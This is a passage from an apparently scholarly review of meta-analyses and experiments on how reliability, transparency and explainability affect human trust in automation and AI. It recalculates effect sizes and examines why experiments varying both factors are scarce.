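Several of the same researchers later extended the work to automation in general. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) pooled 164 comparisons between conditions from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16. Factors related to the automation had an average effect on trust of 0.53 (Hedges's g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples) and an average correlation with trust of 0.41. These figures cover the whole group of factors, and the abstract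 gives no separate result for reliability or transparency.

Factors related to the person had an effect of 0.49 in this larger analysis, compared with −0.02 five years earlier. Part of the change may be real, because the later analysis covered many kinds of machine besides robots. But the earlier figure, like the one for robot performance, came from just two studies, and an average based on so few can change a lot when more are added.

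*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) pooled 65 articles on AI, including chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Reliability and resemblance to humans were both statistically significant predictors of trust, as were many other factors. The abstract does not mention transparency. It also reports no effect sizes, so it supports the claim that reliability matters but does not show how much it matters relative to other factors.

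### Explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies of explainability, meaning how well a system can make its workings or decisions clear to people. In their random-effects model, the average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% interval of 0.174 to 0.218.

That narrow interval is for the average correlation, so a designer can't use it to predict the effect of a particular explanation. I squared was 78%, and the estimated variance of the true correlations was 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations are normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. Some explanations may therefore make almost no difference to trust, while others have a moderate effect.

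Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the results. "Weak" is correct by the thresholds they cite, which count 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. They also report the random-effects result twice, first as 0.196 with a test statistic of 17.1, then as 0.194 with a statistic of 7.7. The two correlations are almost the same, but the second statistic implies a margin of error more than twice as wide.

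The selection of studies is a more serious problem. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative and mixed studies that did not report the necessary statistics. Yet they also say that 30 of their 90 studies measured trust by qualitative methods, such as interviews and observation. They don't explain how they obtained correlations from those 30, so it is unclear how many studies the average is based on.

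Even a sound average of this kind would not show that explanations cause trust, because the analysis did not separate experiments from surveys, in which a general liking for a system can raise people's ratings of both its explanations and their trust in it. The analysis also left out performance, so comparing performance with explanations requires a figure from another source.

### Transparency and performance in the same analysis

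In a meta-analysis in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, Yu (2025) pooled 120 studies from 104 articles published up to April 2023 and estimated the effects of transparency and performance on trust by the same method. Contrary to the usual expectation, transparency had a slightly higher average correlation with trust than performance did. The table gives the average correlations, with the number of studies in brackets.

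| Studies | Transparency | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.26 (66) | 0.24 (68) |
| Experiments | 0.25 (61) | 0.15 (29) |
| Correlational studies | 0.47 (5) | 0.36 (38) |

Yu adjusted these figures for inconsistent answers to questionnaires, which weaken correlations. The two overall averages, 0.25 and 0.23 before the adjustment, rose only slightly.

The near tie in the first row is misleading because the two averages come from different mixes of studies. Almost all the studies of transparency were experiments, while more than half of those on performance were correlational, and correlational studies found stronger links for both factors. Among experiments alone, transparency has a larger lead. The 95% intervals are 0.20 to 0.30 for transparency and 0.09 to 0.20 for performance, so they meet only at 0.20.

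The effects also varied greatly within each group. Among experiments, the estimated standard deviation of the true correlations was 0.19 for transparency and 0.13 for performance. A randomly chosen transparency effect would exceed a randomly chosen performance effect by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.19² + 0.13²), or 0.23. If the true effects are normally distributed, transparency would have the larger effect in about two out of three such pairs, so a designer could not safely assume that either factor would matter more in a new product.

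Yu's definition of performance may explain part of the result. It includes accuracy and reliability, but also system quality, ease of use and how useful people thought the system was. An experiment that raised accuracy from 60% to 95% and one that changed how useful a system seemed could both contribute to the performance average. The transparency category is also broad, covering different types of explanation and how interpretable a system was.

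Performance had an average correlation of 0.28 with trust measured as an attitude, but only 0.14 with trust measured as behaviour, such as following advice. This fits the distinction between trust and reliance, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the experiments on performance measured behaviour more often than those on transparency did, performance would look less important for trust than it is. Yu does not report the comparison between performance and transparency separately for each kind of measure.

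Trust was much more strongly linked to people's beliefs about performance than to performance itself. In eight studies, the correlation between trust and how able people thought the AI was averaged 0.70. Questions about ability and trust often overlap, so some of this probably reflects similar wording. People in a short experiment may also see too few errors to notice a difference in performance.

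Missing data could have affected both averages. Yu left out 67 articles because they did not report a sample size or enough information to calculate a correlation. If researchers are less likely to give full statistics for nonsignificant results, the averages will be too high. Nobody knows whether this would inflate the average for transparency more than the average for performance.

This is still the best pooled evidence comparing reliability and transparency, because one researcher defined both categories and applied the same calculations to each. Yu mostly compared average results from separate sets of studies, so the finding does not contradict the experiments that varied both factors together, in which reliability raised trust more consistently.

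### Accepting AI instead of a human

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) compared capability, transparency and reliability in a single statistical model. It pooled 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with more than 119,000 participants. The outcome was acceptance, which included favourable attitudes to an AI system and decisions to use it. Every study compared AI with a human doing the same job, so a negative effect means that people preferred the human. The average effect was slightly negative (d = −0.15).

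The researchers coded whether the AI in each comparison had certain features, then estimated how much each feature changed d when the others stayed the same. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Feature of the AI | Effect sizes with the feature | Change in d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable than humans at the task | 21 | 0.475 | 0.23 to 0.72 |
| Input transparency | 76 | 0.143 | −0.01 to 0.29 |
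| Process transparency | 7 | −0.255 | −0.62 to 0.11 |
| Reliable, with few errors | 78 | −0.078 | −0.22 to 0.07 |

Input transparency means users can find out what data the AI uses, and process transparency means they can find out how it works. Their estimated effects point in opposite directions, although neither is clearly different from zero. The estimate for process transparency rests on only seven effect sizes, so the true effect could be anything from a large drop in acceptance to a modest rise. Still, a single average for transparency would have hidden the possibility that people welcome one kind of information and not the other.

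Capability had by far the clearest effect, which seems to favour performance. But the researchers coded an AI as capable only if people saw it as better than humans at the task, and that is an obvious reason to choose it over a human. This coding captures something closer to a belief about relative accuracy than to the reliability that most experimenters vary.

The result for reliability is harder to explain. Li and colleagues had been unsure what to expect, because people may take very consistent output as a sign that an algorithm makes the same mistake every time. Another possible reason is that reliability was coded only as yes or no, so small and large improvements counted the same. The estimate was also slightly positive (0.052) when the researchers analysed reliability on its own.

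These figures come from comparing separate studies rather than assigning people to different systems. A study of a capable AI may have had an easier task or more enthusiastic participants, and statistical controls can only partly correct for these differences. Acceptance, like reliance, can also differ from trust.

### Transparency and task performance

Other reviews examined whether people do better work when they can see more about a machine. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Ten studies with conflicting results may be too few to detect an effect, so transparency could still have one. According to a summary of a talk on the research, published by the Toronto human-computer interaction group TorCHI, different ways of making a system transparent had produced contradictory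 results even in similar settings.

Automation researchers have cited Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) and two earlier reviews for a more favourable conclusion, that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without slowing decisions or adding to workload. The two conclusions are compatible, because transparency can help in some studies without a reliable improvement across all of them, and better use of a machine's advice is only one part of performing a task well.

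An earlier review by Bhaskara and colleagues (2020) covered only five studies. Rajabiyazdi (2023) points out that it was a narrative review, in which reviewers describe and compare results without averaging them. Bhaskara's 2017 review had also found inconsistent effects on trust. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, trust rose only when the agent stated its uncertainty. In Selkowitz and colleagues' experiment, trust rose when the agent gave its reasoning, but adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further.

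Averaging can hide a disagreement between those two experiments that a designer would need to know about when deciding whether to show reasons or uncertainty. A meta-analyst who compared the fullest display with the plainest one in each experiment might record two similar rises in trust and conclude that the studies agreed.

### Three results on one scale

To compare a correlation, a difference between groups and a partial eta squared, an analyst has to express them in the same unit. Cohen's d can be calculated from a correlation r, or from a partial eta squared, as follows:

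d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

d = 2 × √(partial eta squared ÷ (1 − partial eta squared))

The first formula treats the correlation as if it came from two groups of equal size. The second applies to a comparison of two separate groups, also of equal size. The results for three of the figures are:

- **Explainability, from Atf and Lewis:** 2 × 0.196 ÷ √(1 − 0.196²) = 0.392 ÷ 0.981 = 0.40
- **Robot performance, from Hancock and colleagues:** already in this unit, 0.71
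- **The Recommender's reliability, from Gegoff and colleagues' experiment with 65% and 90% reliable aids:** 2 × √(0.26 ÷ 0.74) = 2 × 0.593 = 1.19

If trust scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.40 means the average person in the higher group trusts the system more than 66% of people in the lower group do. For a d of 0.71 the figure is 76%, and for 1.19 it is 88%. Measured by d, reliability seems to affect trust about three times as much as explainability does.

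### How easily the ranking changes

That ratio depends heavily on which studies are compared. The figure of 1.19 comes from one experiment, while 0.40 is an average over many. In the driving simulator experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the effect of reliability was not significant, with a partial eta squared of 0.07, which converts to a d of 0.55. Transparency can also have a large effect in a single experiment. In Kox and colleagues' experiment with a robot that left its planned route, spoken updates and a reason for the change had an effect with a partial eta squared of 0.18. This converts to a d of 0.94, which is higher than the pooled figure for robot performance.

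The figure of 1.19 also depends on the 25-point gap in reliability between the two Recommenders. If trust changes at a constant rate with reliability, a gap of about 8 points would have the same effect as explainability (25 × 0.40 ÷ 1.19). A company might therefore gain more trust by explaining its system well than by raising the system's reliability from 90% to 93%, if its customers respond like the people in these studies.

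Converting correlations to d adds another source of error, as the older meta-analyses show. Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.03 between trust and a robot's attributes, which converts to a d of 0.06, but the experiments on attributes they pooled gave 0.47. For automation-related factors, Schaefer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41, which converts to 0.90, but the comparisons between conditions gave 0.53. The converted value was too low in the first case and too high in the second, so the 0.40 for explainability could be higher or lower than what an experiment would find.

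Converted in the same way, Yu's average effects in experiments are 0.52 for transparency and 0.30 for performance, which reverses the order. The ranking of the three results above is therefore suggestive at best, although it agrees with most of the experiments that varied both factors.

All of these averages also measure how much trust rises, so they may not show the effect of a display that calibrates trust well but leaves the average unchanged. This problem doesn't affect better performance, which should raise trust wherever people notice it.

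In four studies that Yu pooled, people who trusted an AI more did worse at the task, with an average correlation of −0.38 between trust and performance. In one of the pooled articles, people planned nutritious meals with an AI's help, and those who trusted it more relied more on its wrong predictions. Four studies are too few to establish a general rule, and people who trusted an AI more would probably do better if it were nearly always right.

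## Why the link has been tested so little

In 2013, Lyons wrote that transparency had "intuitive appeal" but that few studies had tested its effect on how well people and robots work together. Researchers have since filled much of that gap. Yu pooled 66 studies of transparency and trust published by April 2023, and Atf and Lewis combined 90 on explainability. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, found 1,156 articles that measured people's trust in AI. The most cited of them, with more than 9,000 citations, introduced LIME, a method for explaining a machine learning model's individual predictions. The link is therefore no longer under-investigated in general, although some kinds of experiment are still scarce.

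### Which experiments are scarce

Few experiments on transparency have used people who do the job in question. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments from 2000 to January 2021 that varied transparency in safety-critical work. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17. Twelve of these tested non-experts, typically students or local residents. The reviewers counted four as using experts, but two of those used car drivers. Only two experiments tested trained professionals, one with nuclear plant operators and the other with airline pilots.

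Experiments that follow users over time are also rare. Benk and colleagues examined 128 of the most cited articles in their collection, and 88 of them measured trust only once. The rail signallers whom Balfe and colleagues observed had used their system for at least five years, but nobody varied what it showed them.

Behavioural tests of calibration are less scarce. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. But such tests are still a minority of research on trust. Only 33 of the 128 articles measured human performance alongside trust. In six of van de Merwe and colleagues' 17 experiments, people just watched the automation, so they had no advice to accept or reject. Benk (2024) suggests in *Two Decades of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* that measuring behaviour, such as reliance, may give more robust results than questionnaires.

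Experiments that vary both reliability and transparency are the hardest to count. In 2023, Gegoff and colleagues knew of only two, one by Hussein and colleagues and one by Wright and colleagues, but there were at least five others.

| Experiment | What people worked with | Name for performance | Name for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017) | Coffee factory | Reliability | Transparency |
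| Yang and colleagues (2017) | Threat alerts from drones | Reliability | Transparency |
| Papenmeier and colleagues (2019) | Filter for offensive tweets | Accuracy | Explanation |
| Kluy and Roesler (2021) | Factory robots | Reliability | Transparency |
| Eloy and colleagues (2022) | Agent for placing crime prevention resources | Reliability | Transparency |

A similar list by Short from 2026 includes the coffee factory but none of the other four. Seven experiments in about six years is still few, so the work was sparse as well as scattered. But a researcher who believes that only two exist may repeat an earlier comparison or miss a result that conflicts with their own.

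The meta-analysis of trust in robots by Hancock and colleagues is older evidence that the link was neglected. They first searched for articles on robots and trust, then repeated the search with 21 more terms, including "failure rate", "false alarm" and "predictability" but not "transparency". *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), an army report on the same research, lists reliability and the level of automation among the performance-related influences on trust, but its description of these influences doesn't mention transparency either.

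This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The first search could have found a study of transparency even without using that word, and the army report mentions people's understanding of how a robot works as a possible influence on trust. The researchers also noted that they had no usable data on several factors suggested by theory or experts. Of the 168 articles they collected, only 19 qualified for the analysis, and just two of the experiments covered robot performance. By 2011, researchers had neglected most influences on trust in robots, including reliability.

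### A design principle before it was a hypothesis

One proposed cause is that designers adopted transparency before anyone had tested it properly. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe transparency as a design principle and say that nobody had systematically documented the experimental evidence for it. Once people accept a principle, they tend to ask how to apply it rather than whether it works, or whether a more reliable machine would work better.

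In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed the evidence for Chen and colleagues' three-level model, which had dominated human-factors research on transparency for more than five years. They concluded that it would be "premature" to treat the model as validated. Performance only sometimes improved as the model predicted. The results for trust were convincing in one experiment but limited to particular blocks of trials in another.

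*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, displays that showed what the automation was doing to individual components helped operators respond faster and reduced their workload. In the third, an automated agent ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities. These displays brought no clear benefit, and operators detected fewer problems. Skraaning and Jamieson advised developers not to assume that the transparency principle extends to automation that acts like an agent.

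However, the principle's popularity also led to more experiments. The oldest of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed dates from 2014, the year Chen and colleagues published their model, and eight of the 17 used that model. The reviewers suggest that the publication of formal models prompted the experiments. Early adoption therefore does not explain a shortage of transparency research, but it may explain why so much of that research compares displays with each other instead of with reliability.

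### No agreed definition or unit

Transparency has two nearly opposite meanings in engineering. In remote control and computer networks, a transparent system is one that works so smoothly that the user does not notice it. In human factors, it is one whose workings the user can see. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe illustrate the difference with the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down. The developers intended it to run unnoticed, so it was transparent in the first sense but opaque in the second. After the fatal accidents involving this function, its invisibility looked like a design failure. Skraaning and colleagues recommend using the word "apparency" for the second meaning to avoid confusion.

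Human-factors researchers also apply their own definition of transparency inconsistently. Skraaning and colleagues found that some displays put information from one level of the three-level model at a different level, or at more than one level. Even displays from the laboratory that developed the model were inconsistent in this way.

Loose terms can also lead researchers to misreport each other's findings. Benk and colleagues write that Zhang and colleagues' results indicate that explanations can improve trust calibration. In that experiment, the model's stated confidence helped people rely on it at the right times, but the explanations did not. A reader who relied on the summary would draw the wrong conclusion about which kind of transparency to use.

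But the lack of an agreed definition does not seem to prevent experiments, since researchers have studied trust itself without one. Apart from one popular questionnaire, the measures in the 128 articles came from many sources, most of which were used in only one or two articles. Disagreement over definitions does make results hard to combine.

A standard unit may also be possible. Skraaning and colleagues describe work on IEEE P7001, an engineering standard meant to set "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for five groups, including users, accident investigators and the public. If every experimenter reported which level each display met, their results would be easier to compare. The levels would rank displays but would not measure how much more transparent each level was than the one below.

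### The cost of varying both

Experimenters can often change a simulated machine's reliability by editing a list of right and wrong answers, but changing its transparency may require a new display. Gegoff and colleagues varied both. They varied reliability by changing whether the Recommender was right in 20 missions, and gave each group ten missions of its own to keep the difficulty equal. To vary transparency, they consulted Australian defence staff, designed a second version of the display and prepared separate 20-minute training for each version.

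Studying how the two factors interact also takes many participants. Suppose an experimenter divides 200 people equally among four conditions. The average effect of the display comes from comparing 100 people with another 100. To estimate the interaction, the experimenter has to calculate the display's effect separately for each level of reliability, using 50 people against 50, and then subtract one effect from the other. If individual scores vary by a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors are:

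- **Average effect of the display:** √(σ²/100 + σ²/100) = 0.14σ
- **Interaction:** √(4 × σ²/50) = 0.28σ

The interaction estimate is half as precise as the estimate of the average effect, so matching that precision takes four times as many people, or 800 instead of 200. If each session lasts 2.5 hours, as in Gegoff and colleagues' study, that means 2,000 hours of participants' time instead of 500.

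The cost of building displays is a less convincing reason in computer science, where tools such as LIME can generate explanations automatically. This may help explain why there are now so many studies of explanations. But if this cost were the main obstacle, we would also expect researchers to vary accuracy routinely. Some have, in experiments with offensive tweets and job applicants, but Zhang and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues each used a single level of model accuracy for each task. They were asking whether explanations help people work with a given model, which does not require a second model.

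### Information about performance

Another proposed cause is that transparency and performance overlap, because information about a machine often reveals how well it performs. Lyons cites an experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) in which people who were told about a system's reliability adjusted their trust better, but this is weak evidence about the value of explaining a system's reasons.

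This overlap makes many existing results hard to interpret, which is a good reason to vary both factors in one experiment. There is no direct evidence that the overlap has discouraged new experiments, but it may do so indirectly if researchers who show people a reliability figure believe they have already studied both factors.

### The need for right answers

To measure calibration by behaviour, researchers have to know which of the system's outputs were right. This is difficult in real workplaces. When several trains are late, for example, two experienced signallers may disagree about which should go first, and nobody can replay the same delays to find out who was right. It is therefore easier to ask signallers how much they trust the system than to count how often they were right to overrule it.

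Laboratory researchers usually have the right answers. Zhang and colleagues used census records that included each person's income, and Short set the amount of snowfall. Ventura and colleagues also had the right answers for the skin lesions in their study, but they tested only overall calibration. The need for right answers can therefore explain why there are few behavioural studies of real operators, but not why laboratory researchers who have those answers still report only average trust.

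Employers could partly solve the problem by mixing test cases with known answers into normal work. For instance, a hospital could add old scans with confirmed diagnoses to a radiologist's list and record how often the radiologist followed the software when it was right and when it was wrong. This would work only if the radiologist could not recognise the test cases, and the hospital would have to keep them out of patients' records.

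### Other outcomes came first

Human-factors reviewers have often been more interested in other effects of transparency. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for papers on operator performance, workload, effectiveness and situation awareness, but not trust, and they excluded experiments that measured only trust. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis also covered task performance, not trust.

Some of these researchers showed the same preference in a later experiment. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They had a rare chance to test real operators and used it to study situation awareness, workload and task performance.

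There are good reasons for these priorities. Skraaning and colleagues reject the idea that transparency emerged mainly as a response to problems with trust. In a nuclear plant, operators must be able to predict what the automation will do, and regulators must be able to trace why it failed. Both needs would remain even if every operator's trust were perfectly calibrated.

Reviewers' choices affect which results are collected more than which experiments are run. Van de Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have "frequently" studied transparency together with trust. According to Short, a 2023 meta-analysis by the human-factors researchers Sargent, Walters and Wickens found an effect size of 0.81 for trust and 0.45 for dependence on automation. Someone who read only the reviews of performance and workload could easily think the effect on trust had been studied less than it has.

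### Researchers who use different words

Human-factors researchers usually write about "automation", "reliability" and "transparency", while computer scientists write about "AI", "accuracy" and "explanations". Benk and colleagues mapped which journals and conferences their articles tended to cite together. They found three clusters, one of human-factors journals, one of computer science conferences, and one centred on management and economics.

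This division can lead reviews to miss research, as the search terms in the two large reviews show. Benk and colleagues searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "robot", but left out "automation" because they did not count traditional automation as AI. None of their terms for AI appears in the title, abstract or keywords of Gegoff and colleagues' article. The omission may partly explain why only 34 of the 1,156 articles came from human factors. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for words beginning with "explainab", which finds "explainable" but not "explanation".

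Still, the two groups pay some attention to each other's work. About a quarter of the 128 articles that Benk and colleagues reviewed cite Lee and See's 2004 paper on trust in automation, and the paper is especially influential in research on human-computer interaction. But all ten of the most cited works date from 2015 or earlier, so the citations are better evidence of a shared theory than of attention to each other's recent experiments. The articles also seem to use that theory superficially, since only six of them based their hypotheses on a theoretical model of trust.

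Four of the five experiments in the table used the terms "reliability" and "transparency", so differences in wording cannot explain why most of the missing experiments were left out of Gegoff and colleagues' count. But the experiments concerned very different machines, and a researcher looking for work on uncrewed vehicles might not check a study of a coffee factory. At least one also appeared in conference proceedings instead of a journal.

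Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes. The need for many participants is probably the best explanation for the shortage of experiments that vary both factors, because it applies in every field and remains even when the system's explanations are free to produce. Researchers could test this by checking whether such experiments are more common online, where recruiting hundreds of people is cheap.

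### Simulated people in place of real ones

Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026) simulated people in *When to Trust the Machine* because they found few studies of how transparency affects trust over long periods. Their 24,000 simulated people each made 1,000 decisions while using an automated driving assistant that was 60%, 70% or 90% reliable. The assistant gave either no explanation, its confidence, a short reason, or a reason along with its confidence and uncertainty.

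The agents started with trust levels between 0.3 and 0.7, which changed according to preset rules. On average, the learning rate was 0.10 after a success and 0.30 after an error, so agents lost trust about three times as fast as they gained it. The main outcome was calibration error, the gap between an agent's trust and the assistant's reliability. It averaged 0.454 without transparency and 0.261 with the fullest transparency. Hani and colleagues reported a partial eta squared of 0.733 for transparency and 0.272 for reliability, and concluded that transparency mattered more than reliability for calibration.

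A simple calculation shows how such a result depends on the rules. Suppose each success closes 10% of the gap between an agent's trust, T, and 1, and each error removes 30% of its trust. With a system of reliability r, trust settles on average where the expected gains and losses are equal:

r × 0.1 × (1 − T) = (1 − r) × 0.3 × T

T = 0.1r ÷ (0.1r + 0.3(1 − r))

| Reliability | Trust under this simple rule | Trust of Hani and colleagues' agents with full transparency |
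|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.86 |

This rule does not include transparency, so transparency could not affect trust unless the programmer added it. To produce agents whose trust ends close to the system's true reliability, the programmer has to decide how an explanation changes what the agents learn from a success or an error. The simulation can then show the consequences of that decision, but not whether real people learn the same way.

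In Hani and colleagues' results, the trust of agents without transparency barely changed over 1,000 decisions, staying between 0.43 and 0.52 whatever the system's reliability. They concluded that people need transparency to learn how far to trust a system. But in Yin and colleagues' experiments, people who received no explanations relied on a model more after seeing it do well than after seeing it do badly.

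The large number of decisions adds little to the evidence about people, because running more agents only makes the estimates of what the program does more precise. The effect sizes also depend on how much random variation the programmer gives the agents, because partial eta squared rises when the agents differ less. Hani and colleagues treat their partial eta squared of 0.733 as the share of all the variation in calibration that transparency accounted for, but their test statistics imply a share of about 66%.

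Some of the reported figures also conflict. Averaged over the three levels of reliability, the assistant is right on about 733 of every 1,000 decisions. Agents with full transparency followed 429 of every 1,000 recommendations, so they must have rejected at least 304 correct ones, but the paper reports 10.4 per 1,000.

A simulation like this could distort later reviews if someone counted its agents as participants. If it were averaged with ten experiments of 100 people each, weighted by sample size, it would have 96% of the weight. Benk and colleagues avoided this by excluding studies without human participants.

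Simulations are more useful for planning experiments. A researcher could program one group of agents to lose less trust after an error when they see a reason, and another to lose the same amount either way. The results would show how many decisions people would have to make before the two assumptions predicted clearly different levels of trust. An experiment of that length with people could then show which assumption was closer to the truth. Hani and colleagues also call for experiments with people to check their findings and refine the values in their model.
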